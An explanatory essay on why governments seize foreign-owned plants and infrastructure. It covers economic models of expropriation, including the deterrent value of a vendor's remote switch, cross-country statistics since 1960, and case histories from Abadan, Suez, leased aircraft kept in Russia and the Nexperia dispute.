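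Suppose a plant produces 100 a year and *δ* is 0.8. A payment of 20 every year is worth 20 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 100 to the state, which is just enough to stop it from taking the output. The company can do better by delaying the payments. If it pays nothing in the first year and 25 a year afterwards, the whole stream is still worth 100 at the start, so the delay costs neither side anything. But from the second year on, the remaining payments are worth 125 to the state, so the company can safely expand the plant until it produces 125 a year.

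Thomas and Worrall prove the general version of this result. Investment starts below the efficient level and never falls. It eventually reaches the efficient level if the state is patient enough, and otherwise settles below it. If the state does not mind when it is paid, it receives nothing until investment has almost reached its final level. This gives a reason for tax holidays. It also restates the obsolescing bargain, since the company's expected future returns fall as the state's rise. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2023) found such delays in oil and gas investment, production and taxation after 1967, when major powers intervened less often to protect contracts.

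Some companies had already learned to hold back part of their investment. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies built plants in stages, against their engineers' advice, so that they would have something new to offer when a government demanded better terms. Similarly, Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages. A vendor that improves its software every year gives a government the same incentive to keep cooperating, without having to build new plants, provided the improvements are worth waiting for.

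A government can also make a seizure costly to itself. In *Financing Infrastructure in the Shadow of Expropriation*, Acharya, Parlatore and Sundaresan consider projects that private firms manage and outside investors fund. If the government takes too much of a firm's earnings, the firm has less reason to run the project well. A government that has guaranteed to compensate the investors if the project fails would bear part of the loss, so it has a reason to leave the firm alone.

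### Why governments seize anyway

Governments sometimes seize plants even when they run them less well than the previous owners did. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) argue that when the oil price is high, the immediate gain from seizure can be worth more to the government than the later revenue it gives up.

Suppose an oilfield normally earns 100 a year and pays 40 in tax, and the state could earn only 20 a year by running the field itself. The state again has a discount factor of 0.8. In a normal year, leaving the company alone is worth 40 now plus 160 from future taxes, or 200. Seizing the field is worth 100 now plus 80 later, or 180, so the state holds back. If the oil price triples for one year and the tax rate stays the same, leaving the company alone is worth 120 + 160 = 280 and seizing the field is worth 300 + 80 = 380, so the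 state seizes it.

The company could match that by paying 220 in tax during the boom and still keep 80. Guriev and colleagues, writing for the economics site VoxEU, ask why governments do not use taxes that rise with the price, which would preserve the company's incentive to invest. They answer that such a tax schedule is itself a contract, and the government is both a party to it and its only enforcer. A government that can raise the tax to 220 this year can raise it to 300 next time. The company also cannot easily commit to handing over most of its revenue in a future boom.

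In Opp's model, by contrast, fluctuations in output do not lead to seizure, because the company pays the government more in good years and promises more for later. This assumes the company can raise as much money as it needs. Seizures occur when the government suddenly becomes less patient, for instance after a change of regime or when it runs short of cash. Both accounts can be right, since a government may seize a plant because it has more to gain or because it needs money now. Guriev and colleagues found that governments nationalised oil companies more often when prices were high and political institutions were weak.

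Most of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker, although the person who orders a seizure may leave office before the country bears the costs. Christensen models a president who faces elections. Competition for office shortens the time the president expects to stay in power, which makes a quick seizure more attractive, but it also lets voters punish the president for the loss of investment that follows. Christensen predicts that the first effect is stronger at low to intermediate levels of competition, so more competition makes seizure more likely in that range. Courts and legislatures that can overturn the president's decision reduce the risk regardless of the level of competition.

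### A technology edge as a property right

Thomas and Worrall assume that the state cannot run the plant at all. Opp assumes that the state can run it, but badly, and centres the theory on the size of the gap between the state's profit and the company's. If the company would earn a profit of 100 by investing efficiently, the state alone would earn 100*ρ*, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. In the published version, *Expropriation risk and technology* (2012), Opp argues that the company's advantage creates property rights where the law does not, because a government that seizes the project has to use its own inferior methods.

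The advantage must be large enough, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the most generous deal the company could offer without losing money. It gives the state the entire profit every year, *Y* − *I*, where *I* is the investment and *Y* the output.
2. If the state breaks the deal, it gets the whole output *Y* once and its own lower profit every year after that.
3. If breaking the deal is better for every possible level of investment, no agreement can hold, and the company stays away.

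If output is *I* raised to the power *α*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output responds to investment, no agreement can hold once *ρ* exceeds

*δ*^(*α*/(1 − *α*)).

With *α* at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.85, the limit is 0.78, so the company can invest as long as the state could earn no more than 78 per cent of the efficient profit on its own. If the discount factor is 0.7, the limit falls to 0.59.

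The formula also helps to explain which sectors a government takes first. If a new regime is less patient than the last, and the discount factor drops from 0.85 to 0.7, projects that the state could run at 65 or 75 per cent of the efficient profit are no longer safe, while those it could run at only 30 per cent still are. Opp calls this a pecking order, in which the least technical sectors are taken first. The order changes if companies in different sectors agree to withdraw together, because a government that takes one of them then loses the others too. Opp suggests this is one reason large conglomerates are common in emerging markets. A vendor whose software runs a country's ports, mines and power stations could similarly threaten to withdraw from all of them if the government seized one.

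A state can lose income by getting better at running the plant. At first, greater skill lets it demand a larger share of the profit. Past a certain point, the company only just breaks even and has to invest less to keep the project from becoming too tempting to seize, so the state's income falls. In one of Opp's numerical examples, this happens when *ρ* is between 0.51 and 0.59. A government in that range would gain nothing by training a few more engineers, but it might gain by training enough to do without the company.

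*Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler, 2017) describes how reforms that make a foreign asset more valuable can reduce investment where the risk of seizure is high, because they also make the asset more tempting to take.

The protection was only partial in Bolivia, where foreign gas companies' expertise kept them in the country but did not preserve their ownership. According to Opp, the government had to abandon its announced expropriation of the gas sector in 2006 because it lacked local expertise. But Guriev and colleagues count Bolivia among the countries that forced foreign companies to make concessions, and quote its vice-president as saying that the companies could stay and earn profits but could never again own the gas.

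### A plant with a remote switch

The simplest of these models have two steps. In *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts 2015), a firm decides whether to invest, and the government then decides whether to expropriate. A remote switch changes the second step, as the example of a hypothetical plant shows.

The plant yields 100 a year and pays 40 of that in tax. If the state seizes it, the state gets a fraction *q* of the output and bears costs of 20 a year, including the cost of running the plant. It therefore seizes the plant if

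100*q* − 20 > 40, that is, if *q* > 0.6.

If the state can keep the plant running at 80 per cent of its former output (*q* = 0.8), it gains 20 a year by seizing the plant. If a remote command would cut *q* to 0.3, the state would lose 30 a year. The threat of that command fails to deter seizure if another supplier can replace the disabled software and restore *q* to 0.7.

| Situation after seizure | *q* | State's yearly income | Tax given up | Does the state seize? |
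|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines keep working | 0.8 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Vendor disables the machines | 0.3 | 10 | 40 | No |
| Another supplier replaces the software | 0.7 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Machines disabled, but output is worth 250 and the tax is still 40 | 0.3 | 55 | 40 | Yes |

The last row applies the argument about oil prices. A plant that has become valuable enough is worth seizing even when most of it no longer works. A tax set at 40 per cent of output would then yield 100, which would deter the seizure if the state trusted the owner to keep paying.

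A substitute supplier also takes time to arrive. Suppose the state earns 10 a year for two years after the seizure and 50 a year from then on. Compared with collecting the tax of 40, it loses 30 in each of the first two years and gains 10 in each later year, so it needs six more years to catch up. The seizure is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.8. A switch that stops the plant for only two years can therefore deter an impatient government but not a patient one.

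The threat to disable the plant must also be credible. *Expropriation and Control Rights* (Schnitzer 1996) studies an owner who can respond to excessive taxes by idling the plant and shifting production abroad. Suppose the plant earns 100 a year at full use and 20 when the owner leaves it partly idle. A state with a discount factor of 0.8 could take 100 once and 20 a year afterwards, which is worth the same as a steady tax of 36 a year, so it will not accept a lower tax. If moving production abroad would earn the owner an extra 30 a year, the owner will pay up to 70 a year to stay. The two sides can agree on any tax between 36 and 70 that also lets the owner recover the original investment.

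The owner has little protection if idling the plant hardly hurts the state. If the plant still earned 90 when idle, the owner would have to pay at least 92 in tax. But the agreement also fails if the owner can leave too easily. An owner who could earn an extra 70 abroad would pay no more than 30 to stay, and the state, expecting the owner to leave soon, would take everything at once. An owner may therefore prefer a plant that is costly to abandon.

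In Schnitzer's model, the owner can idle the plant only until the state formally expropriates it. A remote switch would let the owner idle it even after the state has seized it and soldiers hold the building.

### When the switch does not protect the owner

Remote disabling protects owners against states only if whoever holds the switch would use it on the owner's behalf, and the holder is often a vendor with interests of its own. With the vendor's help, the state in the example could keep *q* at 0.8 and earn 60 a year. It could pay the vendor up to 20 a year on top of the vendor's usual fees and still do at least as well as it did from the tax. The owner could offer more, since it has the whole business to lose, but would then be paying the vendor for protection. The vendor's other customers may restrain it, because they will notice if it works for a government that has just expropriated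 one of them.

If a foreign state controls the vendor, the switch may discourage the local state from seizing the plant, but it also exposes the owner to disputes unrelated to the plant. Suppose the foreign state orders the vendor to disable the machines during a trade dispute. The plant closes and pays no tax. By seizing it, the local state could earn 10 a year from the disabled plant, or 50 with a new supplier, so it has good reason to take over. The switch deters seizure only until the foreign state uses it, as with the aid that the United States withdrew from Sri Lanka.

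Some governments do not want the output in the first place. A state may take a plant to keep an enemy from using it, or to satisfy voters who resent foreign ownership. Opp allows for such motives by adding a "control rent" to the value of seizure, and finds that it has the same effect as greater skill at running the project. If control of the plant is worth *D* a year to the state, it seizes when

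100*q* − 20 + *D* > 40.

With the machines disabled and *q* at 0.3, any *D* above 30 is enough. A switch that disables the plant could deter only economically motivated seizures, because a state that just wants the plant to stop can leave it idle anyway. Thomas and Worrall accept that many expropriations were primarily political, such as those in Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72, but argue that economic considerations largely explain many others.

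The state may also put pressure on the people who can turn the machines back on. Eaton and Gersovitz assume that skilled managers are free to leave, but a government can detain an engineer who holds the administrator password, or threaten the vendor's other business in the country. If it expects to get the password with probability *p*, and would earn 60 a year with it and 10 without it, its expected annual income is 10 + 50*p*. This exceeds the tax of 40 when *p* is above 0.6. A vendor can lower that probability by keeping every password and signing key abroad, which also makes its local staff less useful as hostages. The owner then depends entirely on a distant company and on any government that can give that company orders.

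## Statistical studies of expropriation

The models predict which plants a state will take and when. To test such predictions, researchers have counted expropriations of foreign companies in developing countries since 1960 and compared them by year, country and industry. Most were in mining, oil, manufacturing, farming and banking, but the counts also include utilities, transport and communications.

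### What counts as one expropriation

Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (less developed countries), began the count that most later work relies on. Kobrin counts "acts", in which a government forces any number of foreign firms in one industry to give up ownership in a given year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, explains that counting firms instead would give 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka 233 times the weight of the huge International Petroleum Company in Peru. Counting acts avoids this problem but gives one small factory as much weight as a national oil industry.

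*Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries* (Andersson, 1989) lists four forms an act of expropriation can take: formal expropriation, intervention, forced sale and a renegotiated contract that transfers ownership. An act counts only if the owner gave up the property involuntarily. Kobrin, and later Michael Minor, found cases by searching published sources. Andersson suspects that they missed some forced sales, which can look like ordinary business deals.

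Andersson counts 574 acts of expropriation affecting about 1,550 firms between 1960 and 1985, while Kennedy counts 598 acts for the same years. Minor (1994) extended the series to 1992, and Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (2010) extended it to 2006.

### The wave of the 1970s

Between 1968 and 1976, governments carried out 72 per cent of the acts of expropriation in Andersson's data. The number peaked at 83 in 1975, then averaged only 16 a year from 1977 to 1979. *Crisis and contract breach* (Jensen, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) uses a data set that draws partly on Hajzler's work and covers 80 developing countries from 1971 to 2006. In that data set, the numbers fell far and recovered little.

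| Period | Expropriations | Average per year | Africa | Latin America | Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 205 | 51 | 92 | 81 | 32 |
| 1975–79 | 170 | 34 | 114 | 35 | 21 |
| 1980–89 | 16 | 1.6 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 1990–99 | 23 | 2.3 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 2000–06 | 25 | 3.6 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

A small number of governments carried out most expropriations. Kennedy studied 79 countries, which had more than 300 governments from 1960 to 1985, and found that 28 of these governments carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation. The others averaged less than one act each. Nineteen of the 28 had come to power by force or after a violent struggle for independence, usually in countries where foreigners had ruled or still owned the main industries. Kennedy concludes that these governments were reacting against dependence on foreigners more than calculating what each plant would earn.

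Governments also influenced one another. Andersson argues that a country loses less by nationalising when its rivals do the same, because investors then have fewer safe alternatives. A small change could set off seizures in many countries at once. If so, the hundreds of acts in the 1970s provide less evidence about the causes of expropriation than the same number of independent decisions would.

Kennedy summarises four reasons Kobrin gave for the later fall in expropriations. By 1976 governments had already taken nearly all the foreign mines and oilfields. Memories of colonial rule were fading, and officials had learned to regulate foreign companies without owning them. Governments also needed foreign capital to pay their debts. Kennedy doubted that this need for capital would restrain them for long, since debt is itself a form of dependence and might bring radical governments to power. Minor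 thought expropriation unlikely to return soon, because governments were privatising their own companies and many now gave foreign investors legal protection. Hajzler found that expropriations had increased since the mid-1990s but remained far below the level of the 1970s.

### The sectors that governments took

According to Andersson, natural resources accounted for 31 per cent of the expropriation acts between 1960 and 1979, and manufacturing for 27 per cent. Banking and insurance made up 12 per cent and agriculture 9 per cent. The remaining 21 per cent combines utilities, transport and communications with trade, so infrastructure has no separate share.

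These shares do not measure the risk to an individual company, because some sectors contained many more foreign companies than others. Kobrin compared the acts with the number of foreign firms in each sector up to 1976 and found that infrastructure, natural resources, and banking and insurance were among the most exposed, while manufacturing and trade were safer. The 21 per cent share includes trade, so it probably understates the risk to infrastructure.

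Hajzler found that mining and petroleum remained especially vulnerable to expropriation from 1993 to 2006. Yet foreign investors had put a larger share of their money into natural resources in the countries that expropriated than in those that did not. Hajzler calls this puzzling because investors have traditionally considered such projects risky. The difference also complicates comparisons between countries, since a government with many foreign-owned mines has more to expropriate, whatever its attitude to property.

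### Oil prices and political institutions

Guriev and colleagues studied oil because seizures of oil companies are easy to observe and there is a long record of world prices. Their VoxEU article covers 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned producers between 1960 and 2002. They measured how far each year's oil price was above or below its long-term trend. To measure political institutions, they used the limits on a leader's power and the level of democracy.

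Countries with weak institutions may differ from others in many ways that also affect expropriation, so Guriev and colleagues repeated the test with country fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself in other years. Expropriation was still more likely when the oil price was high and when institutions were weaker than usual for that country.

The finding on institutions rests on broader evidence, because institutions change at different times in different countries. All countries face the same world oil price in a given year, so the finding on prices depends on a few booms. The largest came in the 1970s, when governments were seizing property of every kind, so the link with prices could be a coincidence. That is less likely because oil nationalisations almost stopped when the price fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then resumed when it rose again. Hajzler also found that the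 timing of expropriations followed mineral prices.

### Financial crises and outside lenders

In Opp's model, governments that run short of cash may seize plants. Investors seem to agree. In a survey by the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the World Bank Group's insurer against political risk, 66 per cent of investors said a financial crisis raises the risk of expropriation, and only 10 per cent said it lowers the risk.

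Jensen and colleagues found the opposite. In the year after a banking, currency or debt crisis, a country carried out 54 per cent fewer expropriations than it otherwise would have. They used a statistical model for counts of rare events, again with country fixed effects, and allowed the influence of a crisis to fade over eight years. They argue that a government in crisis badly needs foreign money, and a seizure would frighten off investors and lenders.

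In the same model, agreements with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are associated with 39 per cent fewer expropriations. Countries also expropriated less when they owed more to the World Bank. Jensen and colleagues believe the investors' home governments use their influence over these lenders. American law, for instance, requires the United States to oppose loans from international banks to governments that take American property without paying for it. Other researchers think the IMF itself enforces respect for property, and the statistics fit either explanation.

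They also leave cause and effect uncertain. A new government that favours foreign business may both sign an IMF agreement and leave foreign companies alone, in which case the agreement itself prevents nothing. Fixed effects do not solve this problem, because they remove only the lasting differences between countries. Timing is also a problem, because debt crises were common in the 1980s, after expropriation had collapsed almost everywhere. Jensen and colleagues allowed for a steady trend, but the fall in expropriation around 1980 was sudden, so some of it may appear in the model as an effect of the crises.

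Earlier research seems to show the opposite. David Jodice compared countries' seizures of natural resources between 1968 and 1976 and, according to Andersson, found more where export earnings were unstable. Both results can be true, because Jodice compared unstable countries with stable ones, whereas Jensen and colleagues compared countries in crisis with the same countries in calmer years. An unstable country may expropriate more than stable countries do, but less during a crisis than in its calmer years.

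For infrastructure, the restraint may be weaker than the average suggests. In 2002, amid fears of a fiscal crisis, the Philippine government expropriated an airport terminal part-owned by the German company Fraport, then left it unused for years while it struggled to complete the building. Governments in crisis may also rewrite power and water contracts to keep household bills from rising. The owner loses income but keeps the plant, so the statistics record no expropriation. This may partly explain why investors fear crises more than the number of recorded expropriations would justify.

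### Whether advanced technology protects a plant

Kobrin's data fit Opp's prediction that governments take the least technical sectors first. Andersson reports that a foreign investment was highly exposed to expropriation once its technology was mature and easy to copy, and local people had learned to manage it.

But the vulnerable plants had other things in common. Mines and oilfields cannot move, and foreign ownership of them caused particular resentment. About three-quarters of expropriations were of subsidiaries wholly owned by a foreign parent, with no local partner to object. Jensen and colleagues add that governments with large incomes from natural resources may care less about their reputation among investors. Any of these factors could produce the same pattern even if technology had no effect. To isolate technology's effect, researchers would have to compare plants that differ in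 how hard they are to run but are otherwise alike.

Evidence about the skill of governments is just as ambiguous. If being hard to run protects a plant from seizure, governments should seize more as they become more capable. Jodice found that takings of natural resources increased with government revenue and with a country's income, except among the richest countries, where they declined as income rose, perhaps because those countries had already taken over their resources. Yet Kobrin thought expropriation declined after 1976 mainly because governments had become more skilled, since officials who understood an industry could tax and regulate it without taking it over.

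Kennedy's findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. The 28 governments that carried out most of the expropriations took foreign companies in every major part of the economy, including manufacturing and banking. Iran did this in 1979–80, even though it had earlier regulated foreign companies with unusual skill and its revolution had driven out many of the people who could run them. Kennedy argues that the new leaders wanted to remove Western influence and did not weigh the economic cost. Technology may therefore deter governments that take one plant at a time for profit, but it may offer little protection against a revolution.

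*The Operational Hedging Properties of Intangible Assets* (Doukas and Padmanabhan, 2002) measures how share prices responded to 114 newspaper announcements between 1965 and 1988 that American companies were giving up foreign operations under pressure. It divides the companies by how much they spent on research and advertising relative to their total assets, compared with others in their industry. Over the day of the announcement and the day before, shares in the low spenders fell about 1.1 per cent more than the market's movements would predict. Shares in the high spenders fell about 0.1 per cent more than predicted, which could easily be chance.

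Doukas and Padmanabhan argue that companies with valuable knowledge or brands can replace the lost income elsewhere. Their evidence that these companies fare differently from others is fairly weak, because the difference disappears when measured over the eleven days around the announcement. In addition, 26 of the cases were departures from South Africa, which no government there had strictly forced. Even if the result holds, it concerns the company rather than the plant, since a company may lose a factory and hardly suffer if the knowledge behind it is held elsewhere. All the companies in the sample had come under pressure, so the study cannot show whether advanced technology made such pressure less likely.

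### What the counts miss

None of these counts goes past 2006, so they leave out the takings that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the sanctions against Russia. Most of their cases are much older. Of the 439 expropriations that Jensen and colleagues studied, 375 happened before 1980, when few plants depended on software and hardly any supplier could stop one from abroad. Kobrin recorded how easily others could copy a technology, which doesn't show whether its maker could switch it off. For example, a simple solar park may be easy to copy even if its manufacturer can shut it down remotely.

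The statistics also mostly miss "creeping" expropriation, in which a government takes a company's income through selective taxes, fines or regulations without taking ownership. A count of ownership transfers leaves out, for example, a power company that keeps its title but may no longer set its prices. In the MIGA survey, 37 per cent of executives said that their company had suffered a breach of contract in the previous three years, compared with 9 per cent who reported an expropriation. Such counts can also include transfers that left control with the former owners. Morocco is among Kennedy's 28 governments, but some analysts argue that the former owners kept effective control of the companies it took.

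Threats that succeed are even harder to count. Jensen and colleagues examined 34 disputes over projects insured by MIGA, in which a government's actions had raised fears of expropriation. The disputes were usually settled because the government changed its position. Most of the governments were worried about their reputation or under pressure from the World Bank, the IMF or a powerful state. Jensen and colleagues chose only disputes settled before an insurance claim for expropriation, so their study cannot show how often such pressure fails.

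In other disputes the company gives way, paying more tax or accepting a lower price to keep its plant. Contracts may reveal some of these concessions. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* uses tax data from 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries to study how companies and governments divide the risk of price changes. Contracts don't record the plants that investors chose not to build for fear of seizure. A low count of seizures for one kind of plant may mean that governments leave such plants alone, or that investors build them only where they feel safe.

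## Case histories of seized infrastructure

Counts of expropriation show that an asset changed hands, but not whether it kept working. Case histories can show this if they establish who held the site, who could run it, what the former operator withheld, and how much the asset produced afterward.

Four cases have left enough evidence to answer most of these questions. Iran took the Abadan oil refinery in 1951 and Egypt took the Suez Canal in 1956, both too early to be included in the counts. Russia kept several hundred leased Western aircraft in 2022, and the Dutch government took powers over the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. All four are famous because they led to an international crisis or an enormous lawsuit, so they can help explain how a seizure succeeds or fails but are a poor guide to how often either happens. A government that takes a plant, keeps its staff and settles with the owner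 attracts much less attention. For example, Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft after the invasion of Ukraine, and ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) mentions this only as a precedent.

### Abadan and the closed oil market

In March 1951 Iran's parliament nationalised the oil industry, which the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, ran under a concession granted in 1933. The company's refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Iran held the site, and most of the workers were Iranian, but British staff filled most of the senior technical posts. Iran invited them to stay and work for the new National Iranian Oil Company, but almost all refused.

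Iran required each tanker captain to sign a receipt acknowledging that the cargo belonged to Iran. The company told its captains to refuse, and the tankers left empty. The refinery could no longer ship its products, so its storage tanks filled up and it shut down at the end of July. The last British staff left in early October.

Iran had no ocean-going tankers. The big oil companies controlled much of the world's fleet and would not buy Iranian oil, and Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone else who did. In 1952 British forces diverted a small tanker, the *Rose Mary*, to Aden, then a British colony, where a court awarded its cargo to Anglo-Iranian. Courts in Venice and Tokyo later rejected the company's claims to other cargoes, but Iran still exported little oil and had to offer large discounts.

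Iran produced about 666,000 barrels of oil a day in 1950 and about 20,000 in 1952. Its former customers managed without it because other countries pumped more. World production rose over the same two years from about 10.9 million to 13 million barrels a day, an increase of more than three times Iran's 1950 output.

Abadan is weaker evidence than it seems that a technological advantage protects an investor, because the refinery stopped while British engineers were still in the town. Iranian staff later ran part of it to supply the home market. It remains unknown whether they could have run all of it, because they could not have sold the output.

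Iran kept the refinery despite the loss of revenue. The prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, held out for two years, until a coup backed by American and British intelligence removed him in August 1953. The economic models imply that his government put a high value on control for its own sake.

### Suez and the replacement pilots

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company by decree on 26 July 1956, and Egyptian officials occupied its offices the same evening. The company's main shareholders were the British government and French investors. It employed about 200 pilots, who guided ships through the narrow channel, and only about 40 of them were Egyptian.

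The company first told its foreign staff to stay while governments negotiated. In mid-September it released them, and most of the foreign pilots left. Britain and France expected traffic to back up, which would have supported their argument that only an international body could run the canal. But the new Egyptian authority gave its remaining pilots longer hours, promoted others and hired more from abroad. Ships kept passing at close to the usual rate of about 40 a day.

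Egypt did not get all the income at first, because many British and French shipowners kept paying their dues into the old company's accounts in London and Paris. Egypt let their ships through anyway, giving up revenue but denying the British and French governments an excuse to intervene.

Israel, Britain and France intervened anyway, with Israel attacking first at the end of October. Egypt sank ships in the canal, closing a route that had carried about two-thirds of Europe's oil until April 1957. This stopped traffic, which the pilots' departure had failed to do. After a United Nations salvage fleet cleared the wrecks, Egypt resumed running the canal, and British shipowners were soon paying it dues.

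### Why Egypt kept its traffic and Iran lost its exports

Skill explains part of the difference. The canal has no locks, and a ship's pilot from another difficult waterway can learn it fairly quickly. A refinery is a series of connected units in which a mistake can cause an explosion. But Abadan closed before its skilled staff left, so a shortage of skill cannot have caused the initial shutdown.

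The availability of substitutes mattered more. Egypt needed perhaps 150 people with a skill that sailors in many countries had, but Iran needed a fleet of tankers, most of which belonged to companies that did not want other governments to copy Iran. Iran's customers also had better alternatives. Refiners could buy oil from Kuwait or Saudi Arabia instead, while ships that avoided Suez had to sail around Africa.

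Egypt also didn't need third parties to deliver what it sold, because ships came to the canal. Iran had to send its oil by sea in other companies' tankers, to ports where courts might hand it to the former owner. A seized power station that supplies the city around it is like the canal in this respect, while a seized factory that exports components is more like Abadan, even if its machines run perfectly.

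### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

Russian airlines already had the aircraft they leased from foreign companies, so the state only had to stop the planes from leaving. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a judgment of more than 200 pages from a London insurance trial, gives the fullest account.

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union and Britain banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia. The leasing companies cancelled their leases and demanded the aircraft back. Russian officials at first relied on meetings, telegrams and public recommendations to keep airlines from returning them. A government resolution that took effect on 10 March banned the export of aircraft. A law signed on 14 March, and the rules that followed, let Russia register the aircraft and certify them as airworthy without the owners' consent.

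That month the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told a parliamentary committee that "we took someone else's property". In June he told a television interviewer that "we did not expropriate anything from anyone", because the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into special accounts. He later said that foreign owners had tried to take back 595 aircraft and that Russia had lost 75.

In nearly every case, the outcome depended on who had possession of the aircraft. AerCap, an Irish leasing company, recovered only one aircraft without the airline's cooperation, a jet that was in Turkey when AerCap cancelled the lease. The airline Azur cooperated. Its staff told AerCap that they would fly a jet to Egypt, pull out some circuit plugs and report a technical fault so that AerCap could have the jet arrested. The plan worked, but Egypt, under Russian pressure, held the jet for months. In June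 2022 AerCap obtained a court order in Sri Lanka against an Aeroflot jet. Russia threatened to cut off a facility for oil and gas exports to Sri Lanka, which let the jet go within four days.

The Russian airlines could operate the aircraft fairly easily because they had their own pilots and mechanics, but foreign suppliers withheld parts, technical support and the use of their workshops. Bermuda, where many of the jets were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates on 12 March, and Russia replaced these with its own. The Russian certificates were enough for domestic flights but did not protect an aircraft from arrest in a country that sided with its owner, so Russia kept most of the disputed aircraft at home or sent them only to friendly countries.

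None of this could stop an aircraft overnight, because an airliner does not need permission from its maker's servers to take off, and no lessor could disable one from abroad the way a supplier disabled tractors stolen in Ukraine that spring. The loss of support took effect slowly, as parts wore out and inspections fell due. Airlines took parts from grounded aircraft and bought others through intermediaries in countries that had not joined the sanctions. In 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus to Iran for repair, because Iranian mechanics had decades of practice maintaining Western jets under sanctions.

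Some aircraft did go out of service. The small airline I-Fly could not do the maintenance one jet needed and left it parked at Vnukovo airport in Moscow. An executive of the jet's owner, Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, called it "a paperweight". In May 2022 the cargo airline AirBridgeCargo asked to return its whole fleet of 18 aircraft because it saw no prospect of keeping them airworthy. In 2024 it got permission to return two of them to a leasing company with Chinese origins.

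Most of the fleet kept flying, at least at first. In 2022 foreign-made aircraft carried about 95 per cent of Russia's air passengers, and a government plan from that June forecast that at least 70 per cent of the foreign fleet would still be working at the end of 2025. Passenger numbers fell from 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but Savelyev said that airports closed since the invasion would have added another 19 million. If so, the loss of Western support reduced Russian traffic very little in the first year. However, as minister he had reason to say this, and the state had spent 174 billion roubles on supporting the industry. A single year is also too short a test, because some of the most expensive maintenance, such as engine overhauls, comes due only every few years.

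### Nexperia and the divided production chain

The Nexperia dispute shows what happens when a state takes control of a company whose production extends beyond the state's borders. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Factories in Germany and Britain produce the wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are formed. Before the dispute, most of these wafers went to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cut them into chips and packaged them.

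The Dutch were worried about Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. According to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials had told the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed. Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reports that the Dutch state wanted to prevent Nexperia from moving operations to China.

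The government and a court used separate powers. In late September 2025 the economics ministry invoked the Goods Availability Act, which let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions (Calatayud and Kirby, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, 2025). Some of Nexperia's managers had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that investigates mismanagement in companies. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares under a trustee's control (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Wingtech remained the ultimate owner but could no longer vote.

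This gave Dutch officials and the court's appointees legal authority over the whole group, but in practice they could direct only the European end of the chain. In October, China blocked exports from the Chinese plant in Dongguan, and carmakers around the world hurried to find other chips. Headquarters responded late that month by suspending wafer shipments to the plant, saying its managers had not kept to the agreed payment terms. Each side had shown that it could stop the supply of finished chips, which neither could make alone in the usual quantities.

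China lifted its export ban after the American and Chinese presidents met in late October, and the Dutch government gave up its powers in November as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. But the court's measures stayed in force, and the dispute between Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese plants continued. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation. It found that the split had severely disrupted production and put deliveries to customers at risk, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

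By late 2026 headquarters still legally owned the Chinese plants but no longer controlled them. It could not even see the state of the system, which is the first part of the test for effective control. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that Nexperia said in October it had asked for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries and received no real answer. The company removed five of them from its accounts, effective October 2025, and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) adds that revenue for 2025 held steady at $2.04 billion, but that figure includes nine months from before the split.

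The court has continued to rule in favour of headquarters, but its rulings have had limited effect in China. On 11 November 2026 it ordered Wingtech to stop interfering with the business and to drop two claims in a Chinese lawsuit. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports possible fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no legal force in China. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), a Chinese state media report, says a court in Dongguan had already frozen assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, including Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the freeze did not affect its daily operations, which is plausible because it had not been running those subsidiaries.

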